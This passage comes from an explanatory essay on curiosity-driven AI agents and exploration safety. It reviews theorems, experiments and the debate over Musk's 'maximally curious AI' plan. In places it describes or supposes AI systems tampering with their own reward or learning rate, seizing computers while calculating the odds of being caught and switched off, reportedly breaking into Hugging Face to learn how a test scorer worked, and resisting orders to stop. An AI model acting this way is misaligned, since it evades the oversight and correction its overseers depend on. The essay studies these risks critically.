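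Byrnes emphasizes that, as learning continues, temporal-difference learning keeps correcting the value function wherever it disagrees with the reward function. He thinks this tends to make the agent's desires fit the reward function more and more closely, including its mistakes. If human feedback counts as reward, the agent may eventually learn to force people to give good feedback. The correction of the agent that loved libraries is a harmless case of the same process.

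The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Turner's essay is about methods that adjust a policy directly, without planning through a world model, although he thinks its main lessons carry over to other methods. Byrnes's agent chooses plans with a value function that keeps learning. The distinction isn't sharp, since a network trained with the methods Turner discusses might learn to plan internally. Byrnes also agrees that the value function, not future reward, determines what the agent does next. In his example, someone who has never taken an addictive drug may avoid it for fear of addiction, even though their reward function would score the drug highly if they took it.

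An agent that understands how it learns can avoid experiences that would change what it wants, which he calls *deliberate incomplete exploration*. It might also hack into its own software and reduce its learning rate. He expects this behavior to be the default for an agent with plans for the distant future, because those plans are more likely to succeed if it keeps caring about them. But he doesn't consider it inevitable, since people are often glad that their desires changed as they grew older.

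The main disagreement is over whether an agent will reach the situations where its desires and its reward function differ. Turner's argument relies on agents not trying everything. The theorems showing that an agent will end up maximising reward require it to explore every option, and he points out that a real agent that did this would soon kill itself.

Curiosity weakens that defence. An agent that values the unfamiliar has a reason to try the experiences that would change its desires, though it may value other things more. Turner has suggested that human curiosity adapts to this danger, so that someone can be curious about mathematics without being curious about a life of crime. But this adaptation requires some experience of desires changing for the worse, which a young agent won't have.

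Recent evidence mostly supports Turner on the narrow question. Language models often exploit badly specified tasks, for instance by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem, but this doesn't show that they want reward for its own sake. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, then gave it the chance to rewrite its own reward function, which it did in only a tiny share of the trials. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, because language models have read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, and training could strengthen thoughts about it.

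With a curiosity reward, the danger doesn't depend on whether the agent's desires come to fit the reward exactly, because either way the agent hasn't been given any particular interest in the things that people need to know. It would want whatever the formula rewards, including Rule 110 or television static, if its desires fit exactly, but it might want libraries if they stopped changing earlier.

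### Whether a reflective agent would keep its curiosity

An agent that understood itself well could ask whether to stay curious. Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that capable minds don't need curiosity, note on the If Anyone Builds It website that approving of a drive is separate from having it. People enjoy their curiosity and approve of it, even in a raccoon trying to open a sealed container. This approval takes extra mental machinery, and culture encourages it. An AI with a curiosity reward might have none of this, and might regard its curiosity as a nuisance.

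People sometimes favor their learned goals over their innate drives. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives the example of an opioid addict who takes naltrexone, a drug that blocks the effect of opioids. By taking it, the addict in effect edits their reward function to agree with their value function. An AGI that wanted above all to help people could remove its own curiosity reward for the same reason.

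But the judgement depends on what the agent already values. Suppose the agent from the hallway completes 10 tasks a day and makes 4 discoveries, most of them useless. If it replaced its curiosity with a calculation of what was worth knowing, it would complete 12 tasks and make 1 discovery. It values each task at 1 and each discovery at w, its weight on the unfamiliar. It would gain 2 tasks and lose 3 discoveries, so it should make the change only if w is below two thirds. The weight is 0.65 after ten doors, so the agent would barely accept the change, but after eleven doors the weight is 0.69 and it would refuse.

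The agent is equally intelligent and well informed in both cases, but in one it has had one more rewarding experience of opening a door. Byrnes describes this as a general difficulty with agents that protect their own desires, because the desires they protect depend on what they happened to learn first, which may vary with the training environment or even with chance.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that a language model might come to treat some of its methods as goals in themselves, as people did. It could then have a taste for investigation that resembled neither human curiosity nor a calculation of what information is worth.

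The order of learning also matters for Byrnes's argument about beginners. If a new agent needs curiosity before it can learn much else, a love of discovery may be among the first desires it acquires. At that stage it would know too little to defend any of its desires. By the time it knew enough, nothing in the hallway would have weakened its love of discovery, because each new door would still have given a reward of 1.

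## Exploration where mistakes cannot be undone

The corridor robot goes back to the start after a wrong move, the caterpillar can return to its weed, and the shop owner can go back to charging $5. Each loses something by exploring, but none of them can make a permanent mistake. Most reinforcement learning theory likewise assumes that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that an agent can get from any state to any other if it acts in the right way, so it can recover from whatever it tries. Many training set-ups also let the agent recover by resetting it after each attempt.

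A self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate this difficulty with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent must choose between two actions without knowing which one leads to high reward forever and which to low reward forever. By the time it finds out, it can't change the outcome. Without prior knowledge or outside help, no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

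### What an asymptotically optimal agent has to achieve

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a more general result about agents that are certain to end up acting as well as possible. These agents know nothing about their environment except that a computer could calculate its probabilities. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an agent's value is its expected discounted future reward, scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step forever has a value of 1.

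The result covers two standards that Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2011. *Strong asymptotic optimality* requires the gap between the agent's value and the best possible value to shrink to zero, with probability 1, in every computable environment. *Weak asymptotic optimality* requires only the average gap over the agent's life to shrink to zero.

Suppose one slot machine pays out two times in three and another one time in three. An agent plays the worse machine at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the better machine the rest of the time. After a million steps it has played the worse machine only 20 times, so its average gap is tiny and keeps shrinking. The agent meets the weak standard in this environment but fails the strong one, because the gap returns whenever it plays the worse machine.

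Both standards compare the agent with the best it could do from its present position. Cohen, Catt and Hutter pointed out in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) that an agent therefore counts as strongly optimal if it destroys itself at the first step and then receives 0 whatever it does. Plaut and colleagues object to the standard because an agent that has chosen Hell would count as a success. The 2020 result is more striking because even a standard this lenient requires so much exploration that the agent will probably destroy itself.

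### How Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq explore

Researchers have found a few agents that meet one of these standards. Three of them start with a probability for every computable environment and update these probabilities as they learn.

*Thompson sampling* is another name for posterior sampling, the method that sent some of the caterpillars to the bush. Here a single agent repeatedly picks an environment to treat as true, and acts on each pick for longer than the last. The probability it gives the true environment never falls to zero, so it keeps returning to that environment. This agent meets the weak standard.

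*BayesExp* also meets the weak standard. It explores in bursts, starting one whenever the information it expects to gain is above a threshold that falls over time. During a burst, it ignores reward and does whatever it expects to change its beliefs most. Between bursts, it maximises expected reward.

*Inq*, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, meets the strong standard as long as it doesn't become more and more far-sighted over time. It considers "expeditions" of every length, including ones that it could have begun some steps ago. At each step, it takes the next action of an *m*-step expedition with probability

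min{1/(m²(m + 1)), η·IG}

where IG is the information that the expedition promised at its start, and η is a constant. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. It is 1/2 for a one-step expedition and 1/1,100 for a ten-step one. Inq decides afresh at every step, so it completes a ten-step expedition only if it chooses to continue ten times in a row. The chance of that is less than one in 10³⁰. The guarantee concerns what happens in the limit, and says nothing about how long this takes.

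Cohen and colleagues (2019) tested approximate versions of Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling in small grid worlds without traps. All three performed about equally well on a 10-by-10 grid, but Inq and BayesExp did better than Thompson sampling on a 20-by-20 grid.

### Why such an agent has to keep trying everything

The 2020 proof assumes that the agent can't get close to the maximum reward at every step from some point on. Cohen and colleagues call this the "No Heaven" assumption. An agent that reached such a state could stop exploring without losing anything. The assumption still allows occasional maximum rewards, even infinitely many. It isn't needed for Thompson sampling, BayesExp or Inq, which keep trying everything either way.

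Suppose an agent has pulled a red lever 50 times and nothing has happened. There is a computable environment that has behaved exactly like the real one so far, but in which the 51st pull brings maximum reward forever. If the agent never pulls the lever again, it will see the same things in both environments, and in the second it will always fall short of the best possible value. An agent with the strong guarantee must do well in both, so it has to pull the lever again. If nothing happens, the same argument applies to the 52nd pull.

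The argument applies to any computable plan, however long, that starts from a situation the agent can recognise and that keeps recurring. Cohen and colleagues call this the "Try Everything" lemma. For agents with the weak guarantee, the lemma covers only situations that continue to take up a fixed share of the agent's time, such as one step in every hundred.

Now suppose that one of the plans has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time it is tried. The agent has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 tries and a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving 1,000. If the opportunity keeps coming up, the agent will keep taking it, and its chance of surviving approaches zero.

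The theorem states that any possible event will, with probability 1, either happen or become *inaccessible*. An event is inaccessible if no recognisable, recurring situation remains in which some plan of a fixed length would cause it with at least a fixed probability.

### Destroyed or incapacitated

The theorem applies equally to winning a chess tournament and to falling off a cliff. The paper's title comes from applying the theorem to the agent's destruction. Either the agent is destroyed, or it permanently loses the ability to cause its own destruction.

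Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation because a person with no means at all of suicide would have lost a great deal of ordinary freedom. Psychiatric hospitals know that patients can kill themselves even with pens. They accept that this reasoning doesn't apply to a chess program, which never had the means to destroy itself. They deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined. The theorem holds whether it means that all future rewards are 0 or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes.

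The word "incapacitated" is more open to challenge. An agent could keep adding backups of itself until no plan of a fixed length was likely to destroy them all. Its destruction would then be inaccessible, although the agent would have lost nothing it wanted. The theorem doesn't rule this out, though the agent would have to survive its own experiments long enough to do it.

### What the theorem leaves open

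Cohen and colleagues noted in 2019 that no program a computer can run is strongly optimal in every computable environment, so the stronger half of the theorem doesn't, strictly speaking, apply to any agent that engineers could build. The proof also depends on the agent never ceasing to take absurd possibilities seriously. An agent that starts with reasonable assumptions about physics could decide that the red lever does nothing.

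Whether fading exploration makes an agent safe depends on how fast it fades. Inq starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of exploring falls to zero. But it can still explore infinitely often. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t will explore about 14 times on average in its first million steps and about 21 times in its first billion, and it will never stop for good. If the probability were 1/t², it would explore fewer than two times on average, however long it ran.

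An agent that explores only when it expects to gain reward can stop exploring completely, as the shop owner did. In an example from the 2020 paper, one button always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 at first and may switch permanently to 1 at some unknown step, but there is a 50 per cent chance that it never will. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second button at the first step is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for not trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the chance that it will never switch rises to 102 in 103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries it again.

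This agent isn't asymptotically optimal, because it might be wrong about the button. AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward across all computable environments, isn't asymptotically optimal either. Given their theorem, Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't jump, though it bothered him that he could never find out.

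The theorem is therefore best read as a warning to designers that an agent certain to find the best possible behaviour eventually must take every risk that keeps coming up.

### When the untried action is the dangerous one

Agents with ordinary curiosity rewards have no such guarantee, but the reward can still draw them towards danger. Suppose a fourth box, D, is next to the three with the coloured lights. The agent has never opened it, and opening it will destroy the agent. With the same uniform prior, the expected information gain from opening D is 0.193 nats, compared with 0.070 for box B, so an agent rewarded only for information gain will open D next. A count bonus also favours D because the agent has never opened it, and neither formula takes danger into account.

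The danger grows over time because everything safe loses its curiosity reward as the agent gets used to it, while a fatal action keeps its full reward until the agent takes it. The RND agents that jumped back and forth over a skull in Montezuma's Revenge were drawn to danger for a similar reason, but they could start a new game when they died.

An agent that expects an action to be dangerous can forgo the curiosity reward for trying it. Suppose an agent expects 1,000 points of future task reward, and estimates that an untried switch has no practical use and a 1 per cent chance of destroying it. Pressing the switch would reduce its expected task reward by 10 points. A curiosity reward of 0.01 wouldn't be enough to make it press the switch, but a reward of 20 would. An untrained agent whose estimates all start at zero doesn't expect to lose anything, so any curiosity reward is enough. The calculation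 also leaves out harm to people unless the designers have included it in the task reward.

Exploring at random can also be fatal. A curious agent is more persistent, because it will plan a long route to reach an action it has never tried.

### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. Most of the time it takes the actions it expects to earn the most reward. To explore, it hands control to a mentor, who could be a person, and watches what happens. The chance that it hands over control depends on how much it expects to learn about the environment and about how the mentor behaves. The formula is close to Inq's, but it uses the information expected from following the mentor instead of from the most informative expedition.

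Mentee's chance of handing control to the mentor is guaranteed to fall to zero, because there is only a finite amount to learn. Its value is also guaranteed to be at least as high as the mentor's in the long run. Once little is left to learn, Mentee can accurately predict how much reward it would earn by following the mentor, so it would notice if its own plans were doing worse. Unlike an agent that only imitates, it can also do better than its mentor.

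The experiment used a 10-by-10 grid with walls, traps and dispensers that gave 1 point three times out of four. Each square had a 20 per cent chance of being a trap, which gave −30 points at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than the mentor, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq. The last three explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7 per cent of its steps.

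These were approximations of the agents that ran on an ordinary computer, so the danger doesn't depend on the infinities in the theorem. But the grid was unusually harsh, and nothing around a trap indicated that it was there.

Mentee's guarantees don't make it safe overall. When it acts for itself, it may misjudge an unfamiliar situation and fall into a trap that the mentor would have avoided. It also needs a mentor whose behaviour is safe. Cohen and colleagues would prefer a mentor who simply vetoes dangerous actions, wherever the mentor can recognise them. But a person may avoid some disasters only because the steps leading to them are too complicated to think of, and might not recognise those steps when an agent began to take them.

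### How often an agent has to ask

A mentor is much less useful if the agent needs constant supervision. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking for help falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even with a perfectly safe mentor.

Their proof divides the possible situations into many small groups. Knowing the right action in one group doesn't help the agent find the right action in another, so an agent that rarely asks has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but over enough steps the risks add up to near certainty.

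Two further assumptions make the problem solvable. An action that is safe in one situation must be almost as safe in similar ones, and the mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent can then act on its own most of the time. It asks the mentor for help when it is considering an action that it has not seen the mentor take in a similar enough situation, whereas a curious agent is drawn to unfamiliar situations.

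With these assumptions, the agent's risk of catastrophe beyond the mentor's and the rate at which it asks for help both approach zero as the planned number of steps grows. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend the result to agents that must also earn reward, in environments with irreversible actions and infinitely many states. They believe this may be the first proof that an agent can do well in such an environment while learning to manage without help.

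The number of requests may still be very large. The bound grows as

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constant factors, a million steps could require about 32,000 requests if n is 1 and about 530,000 if n is 10. These are upper limits for an agent that starts with no knowledge, so a real agent might need far fewer. But describing the real world takes many more than ten dimensions.

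### Exploring within safety constraints

Designers can also limit how much harm the agent may cause. The agent receives a separate *cost*, such as 1 for each collision, and must keep its expected total cost within a budget. It has to do this even while it is still learning what its actions will do.

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, use curiosity to expand what the agent knows to be safe. The agent starts with some policies that the designers already know to be safe and a world model that estimates its own uncertainty. It then repeats these steps:

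1. It works out what each policy would cost if the worst model still consistent with its experience were true.
2. It keeps only the policies that would stay within the budget even then.
3. From these, it chooses the policy that will take it where its model is most uncertain. The size of this uncertainty is its curiosity reward.
4. It updates its model. As the uncertainty shrinks, it can recognise more policies as safe.

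After a set number of attempts, the agent stops exploring for its own sake and pursues the task reward within the same limits. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within the budget on every attempt. The proof assumes that the environment is fairly smooth and that the model's uncertainty estimates are not too low.

On two simple control tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, ActSafe incurred no safety penalties while exploring. A version that used its average model instead of the worst plausible one did incur penalties, as did an explorer without constraints. But both earned more task reward afterwards than ActSafe.

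The harder tests used camera images. In these, the agent first trained its model for 200,000 steps, less than 5 per cent of its total experience, with no penalty for being unsafe. After that, it broke the limits much less than earlier methods did. In three navigation tasks with rare rewards, it broke them only once and clearly outperformed a version that pursued only the task reward.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent like ActSafe may perform very badly during its first phase because it ignores the task. The paper's method, SOOPER, pursues task reward and curiosity together from the start. It also has a cautious policy in reserve, trained beforehand in a simulator or on recorded data.

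Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. If the total reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over. For instance, if the budget is 10 and the agent has already used 6, it may take an action with an estimated further cost of 3, but not one with 5. When SOOPER plans, it ends each simulated attempt where the cautious policy would take over, and from then on counts only the reward that policy could be relied on to earn. It therefore learns to avoid situations where the cautious policy would have to take over.

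SOOPER stayed within its limits throughout learning on all the simulated tasks. Wendl and colleagues also trained it on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. Over five runs, it stayed within its limits and eventually earned about twice as much reward as the cautious policy it started with.

A budget for expected cost can still allow an agent to take a small risk of catastrophe, because a one in a thousand chance of a cost of 1,000 counts the same as a certain cost of 1. The designers also have to know what to count as a cost, which is much easier for a car among tyres than for an agent that might invent new technologies.

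ActSafe and SOOPER both learn from repeated attempts, and the agent starts over after each one, so a race car that hits a tyre can go back to the start. Wendl and colleagues list learning from a single, uninterrupted life and stricter limits on particular states as unsolved problems.

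## Whether curiosity leads an agent to seek resources or to preserve people

An agent that never makes a fatal mistake could still be dangerous, because its experiments may use up things that people need. Some people hope instead that a very curious AI would look after humanity because it found humanity interesting. Both predictions concern agents far more capable than a race car or a game-playing program, so the evidence for them is mostly theoretical.

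### The argument from resources

The case for expecting trouble rests on four claims:

1. The agent strongly wants to find things out, and it will not run out of things to find.
2. Discoveries take energy, matter, computation and time without interruption.
3. The agent can get more of these, and it expects the extra discoveries to be worth the effort and the risk.
4. It doesn't want anything else enough to hold it back.

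If all four were true of an agent, it would try to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off. It would compete with people for land and electricity that it could use for research, even if it didn't dislike anyone. Byrnes's AGI that covers the Earth with supercomputers to calculate π is an extreme example.

*Artificial Agency Program* (2026), which treats curiosity as a desire for learning progress, describes a milder version of the same pressure. A curious agent may benefit from seeing more, doing more, and delegating work to others. The paper predicts that such agents will take up mathematics and physics, because these help them predict as far into the future as possible. It presents this as a natural path for a growing intelligence, but physics research can require very large machines.

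### An agent that wants only knowledge

The clearest test case is the *knowledge-seeking agent*, a theoretical agent whose only goal is to learn as much as it can about its environment. Laurent Orseau proposed it in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) as an agent that needs no teacher to give it rewards. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that it never has to balance exploring against exploiting, because it only aims to explore.

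Like Inq, the agent starts with a probability for every computable environment. In the version studied by Mark Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, its utility is

u(h) = −ρ(h)

where h is everything it has done and observed, and ρ(h) is the total prior probability of the environments that fit h. If the first observation rules out half of the possibilities and the second rules out half of the rest, the utility rises from −1 to −0.5 and then to −0.25. The agent cares only about its utility a fixed number of steps ahead, so it will put up with a dull stretch that leads to greater knowledge later.

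Ring and Orseau ask what different agents would do with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its sensory input with anything it likes.

| Agent | What it wants | What it does with the device |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Reward | Shows itself the maximum reward |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching its goal | Fakes those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | To predict its next observation | Feeds itself something predictable |
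| Knowledge-seeking | To rule out possible environments | Avoids relying on it |

The knowledge-seeking agent has little use for the device because it wrote the program that produces the false observations and can't learn anything about the outside world from them. Ring and Orseau therefore suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. Their arguments are informal and concern whether the agent behaves as its designers intended. An agent that studies the real world is not obviously safer for the people in its environment than one that settles for false observations.

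They also consider what happens if the environment can rewrite the agent's code. The reinforcement learning agent can already give itself the maximum reward, so all it has left to do is survive. The knowledge-seeking agent also tries to survive, since a damaged agent might stop choosing informative actions, but survival isn't enough for it because an agent that only stays intact learns nothing.

The boxes with the coloured lights show why such an agent would protect itself. An agent that looks only one step ahead opens box D, which offers the most information but destroys the agent. If it knows that D is fatal and looks two steps ahead, it expects to learn more by opening box B first and then D, gaining 0.263 nats instead of 0.193. At the next step it again looks two steps ahead, so it puts off D again. It will keep doing this as long as it has anything else to learn.

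Orseau designed his original agent for environments without randomness. It seeks the observations that are hardest to predict, so it is vulnerable to the noisy-TV problem. In a grid world from *AIXIjs* (2017), two agents of this kind got stuck beside a source of noise, while an agent that sought information gain explored normally.

The agent that explored was of a type that Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) introduced in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*. They showed that it doesn't treat noise as information, learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, and avoids inescapable traps. No program can calculate its behaviour exactly. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that a program could approximate it as closely as desired by running longer, but that there would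 never be a way to tell how close the approximation was.

A pure knowledge-seeker would therefore have reasons to protect itself and keep its senses accurate, but no reason to care about people except as things to learn about or learn with.

### Whether there is always more to learn

The first claim in the argument is false for some knowledge-seeking agents. An agent can't expect to learn more than the uncertainty it starts with. If it initially considers about a trillion (2⁴⁰) environments equally likely, it can gain at most 40 bits, which it could get from 40 perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions.

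Inq also starts with finite uncertainty, although it considers every computable environment. Cohen and colleagues ensured this by making the prior probability of an environment proportional to

2^(−K(1 + ε))

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, and ε is a small positive number. The extra factor makes complicated environments unlikely enough to keep the total finite.

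But obtaining a finite amount of information can take enormous resources. The last of the 40 questions might be about particles that only an accelerator the size of a planet could produce. An agent with no other goal would have no reason to leave that question unanswered, so the limit on information would end its research only after it had done everything the research required.

These agents' curiosity is also easier to satisfy because they are idealised to know at once everything that follows from each of their hypotheses. They would learn nothing from the digits of π, for example. A real agent has to do the calculations. If it is rewarded for discovering patterns, it can find new ones indefinitely in Rule 110 and pure mathematics, and more computers will help it find them faster.

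### When resources are worth the trouble

It is fairly easy to show that resources and information would be useful to a curious agent. Free information never has negative value, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that money, energy and computing power make an agent more effective at pursuing any goal.

The word "free" matters, though. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out that he could pursue his goals better if he were a billionaire, but he isn't going to try to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. To predict whether an agent will seek something, we have to compare the benefit of having it with what the agent would have to give up and risk to get it.

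Suppose an agent makes one discovery a day and expects to run for 1,000 days. It could spend the first 100 days seizing more computers, making no discoveries in that time, and then make two a day. If this works, it will make 1,800 discoveries instead of 1,000. If people notice, they will switch it off before it has made any. The plan is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below 44 per cent. An agent that expected to run for only 200 days would gain nothing from the plan, even if it were certain not to be caught.

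Gallow mainly argues against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who claimed in 2014 that almost any final goal would give a superintelligence reasons to preserve itself, improve itself and acquire resources. Bostrom concluded that catastrophe might be the default outcome of creating one. Gallow tests Bostrom's claim by supposing that an agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, with no bias towards any outcome. For any two actions in a single decision, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one.

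Gallow does find that an agent with random desires is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, protect its present desires, and give it more choices later. These tendencies can be slight. In one example with three actions, the agent has a 38 per cent chance of choosing the one that leaves least to chance and a 29 per cent chance of choosing the one that leaves most. He finds no general tendency to acquire resources or to survive, and thinks his results support Bostrom's conclusion weakly at best.

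Gallow's calculation is about random desires, so it doesn't show that a curious agent would be harmless. Most random desires have nothing to do with computers, but an agent that wants to learn as much as possible has a specific use for them. His point about costs still applies to such an agent. The danger is greatest if the agent plans far ahead and expects little resistance.

The fourth claim, that nothing else holds the agent back, is also easy to overlook. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues against assuming that agents will pursue whatever would help them. Its author admits to occasionally bending moral scruples but wouldn't abandon them even for a great advantage. An AGI with a curiosity drive could have scruples too, if its designers knew how to give it some. Byrnes worries that they might get the curiosity right but not the scruples, because curiosity seems much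 easier to write into a reward function.

### What curiosity adds to the danger

Almost any open-ended goal would give an agent similar reasons to acquire resources. An agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible could use the same land and electricity. Limited goals don't give an agent the same reasons. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no use for advanced technology, because developing it would delay the delivery.

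Designers have a reason to give an agent curiosity, and to do so early, but no similar reason to give it a desire for paperclips. Adding a curiosity reward to an agent with a limited task may make its goal open-ended.

A reward for empowerment makes power a goal in itself. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) concludes that an agent may seek power because its reward function rewards control, as well as because power is useful for other things.

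Curiosity can also make an agent interested in someone's suffering. Byrnes describes an AI torn between rescuing him from a fire and watching how he behaves. The AI could help without acquiring anything, but its curiosity gives it a reason not to. A better understanding of fires wouldn't solve this, because the problem is what the AI is trying to do. The paperclip agent might also leave him to burn, but it would have no reason to want the fire to continue.

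An agent may seek information in harmful ways even without a curiosity reward. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The evaluation group METR reported in August that the agents seemed chiefly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. An agent could seek that knowledge only to get a better score.

### Musk's maximally curious AI

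Elon Musk has proposed making AI safe by making it curious. When he launched his AI company, xAI, in 2023, he argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would favour humanity because people are interesting. He compared Earth with Mars, which he considers far less interesting. Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) quotes the proposal at length and criticises it.

Musk preferred making an AI curious to programming it with morality, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI trained to be good could easily flip to the opposite. Alexander sees little evidence that this happens in practice. He adds that if it did, a curious AI could also flip to preferring boring things, and might clear away cities in favor of moon dust.

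Musk has kept to the idea since then. The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won’t save humanity* quotes a video in which he calls maximally curious and maximally truth-seeking AI the safest kind. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Breaks His Silence on the Terminator Style Threats* reports him saying that the goals of Grok, the company's language model, were to be "eternally curious to know the deeper truth" and to appreciate beauty. He didn't explain how training would give it these goals.

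Musk's more recent remarks suggest that he expects much to depend on AI's goals. The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) covers an interview recorded the day before OpenAI disclosed the July attack. Știrile ProTV's *Elon Musk, predicție sumbră despre inteligența artificială* reports a later speech to staff at Cursor, a programming company he had just bought. He told them that people would not be able to control AI, so his company, by then called SpaceXAI, had to be the first to build technology that would control it automatically. Frank Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, found it impossible to follow Musk's reason for needing to build powerful AI first.

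Musk may no longer regard human survival as the aim. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Musk doesn't seem very concerned about whether humans survive, as long as the AIs that remain are conscious and intelligent. Mowshowitz is a severe critic who thinks Musk is confused about alignment, so Musk might describe his own view differently.

Schmidhuber, who first proposed rewarding learning progress, has a related but more qualified view. He has said in talks and interviews that curious AIs would be fascinated by life and by their own origins in human civilisation, at least until they fully understood them. This limit follows from his theory, in which an agent rewarded for learning progress is interested in people only while its understanding of them is improving. He expects curious AIs to be mostly interested in one another and to move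 into space, where there are far more resources.

### Interesting and well treated

One of Alexander's objections is that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their research usually harms the flies. An AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or it might want to compare them, perhaps by letting half of humanity flourish and making the other half suffer as a control group. Researchers have sometimes built colonies of happy, healthy rats to see what would happen, but afterward they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

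A curious AI might also be interested in the wrong things about people. If it found fingerprints to be the most complex part of the human body, it might grow a trillion fingers in vats, and if it found food very predictable, it might feed everyone sludge.

Even an AI that wanted to understand people properly might not need many of them. Alexander suggests that it could dissect a few thousand and then run simulations, and Soares argues that keeping people around isn't an efficient way to satisfy curiosity. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose an agent starts with a uniform prior over the share of people who would behave in a certain way. Observing 1,000 people would give it about 3 nats of information about that share. Observing all 8 billion would give it about 11 nats, which is less than four times as much information from 8 million times as many people.

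The calculation assumes that the agent is asking a single question whose answer never changes. The best reply on Musk's behalf is that people keep creating new things to learn about, including languages, inventions and works of art. An AI might learn more from a civilisation left alone for a thousand years than from any experiment on the people alive today. A crude simulation couldn't replace that civilisation, because the AI would need real people to check whether the simulation was accurate.

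Destroying humanity would also be irreversible. An agent that values knowledge would have a reason not to do it, since it would lose a source of information without knowing what it might have learned. Sparing humanity might also require giving up very little if the AI could use the rest of the solar system, because the Earth contains only about three millionths of the solar system's mass.

These replies make Alexander's prediction less certain. He expects a maximally curious superintelligence to scan everyone, vaporise the originals, run its simulations, and eventually take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator. But the replies support keeping people as a source of information, which is compatible with holding them captive or provoking wars to see how they end. The AI would also lose little by sparing the Earth later, but not at first, when it is still confined there and people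 can still switch it off. Musk's comparison with Mars is the wrong one for an AI that can reshape planets. It would compare the Earth as it is with the most interesting thing it could turn the Earth into, which Alexander suggests might be a world of intelligent lizards.

Nobody knows how to give an AI the kind of curiosity Musk has in mind, either. Alexander imagines training one by rewarding it whenever it acts curious. The AI explores the jungles of Guatemala, sends probes to the moons of Neptune, and passes every test. But it might have learned to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could achieve this by emptying the solar system, because nothing would then be left that it didn't know. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and ban people from having children because new people would make the world more complicated.

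The formula for information gain wouldn't reward an agent for emptying the solar system just to be certain about it, since that certainty would come from having less to know. But the agent in Alexander's example learns from rewards for particular expeditions, not from the formula, and those rewards are equally consistent with wanting to finish learning and wanting to keep learning.

Alexander objects to relying on an AI's goal of understanding the universe to keep people safe, but not to the goal itself. He would rather have an AI that follows orders, because its owner could tell it to be maximally curious and then to stop if it started dissecting people. An AI built from the start to be maximally curious might disobey the order to stop because the dissection interests it more.

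## Bounded, satiable and domain-restricted curiosity

Scott Alexander's maximally curious AI is dangerous partly because it can never learn enough. A designer who needs curiosity to get an agent started could weaken the drive in several ways. A *cap* limits the total reward the agent can earn from curiosity over its lifetime. A *satiable* drive fades once the agent has learned enough for now and returns later. A *domain restriction* rewards discoveries only in certain subjects. An agent can have any of these limits without the others. With only a cap, it may earn its curiosity reward in any subject. With only a satiable drive, its curiosity keeps returning indefinitely. An agent that is curious only about chemistry may still have no limit on how much chemistry it tries to learn.

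### A cap on the total

Limiting the size of each curiosity reward doesn't limit the total. An agent that gets 0.25 points per step for watching television static will collect 2,500 points over 10,000 steps.

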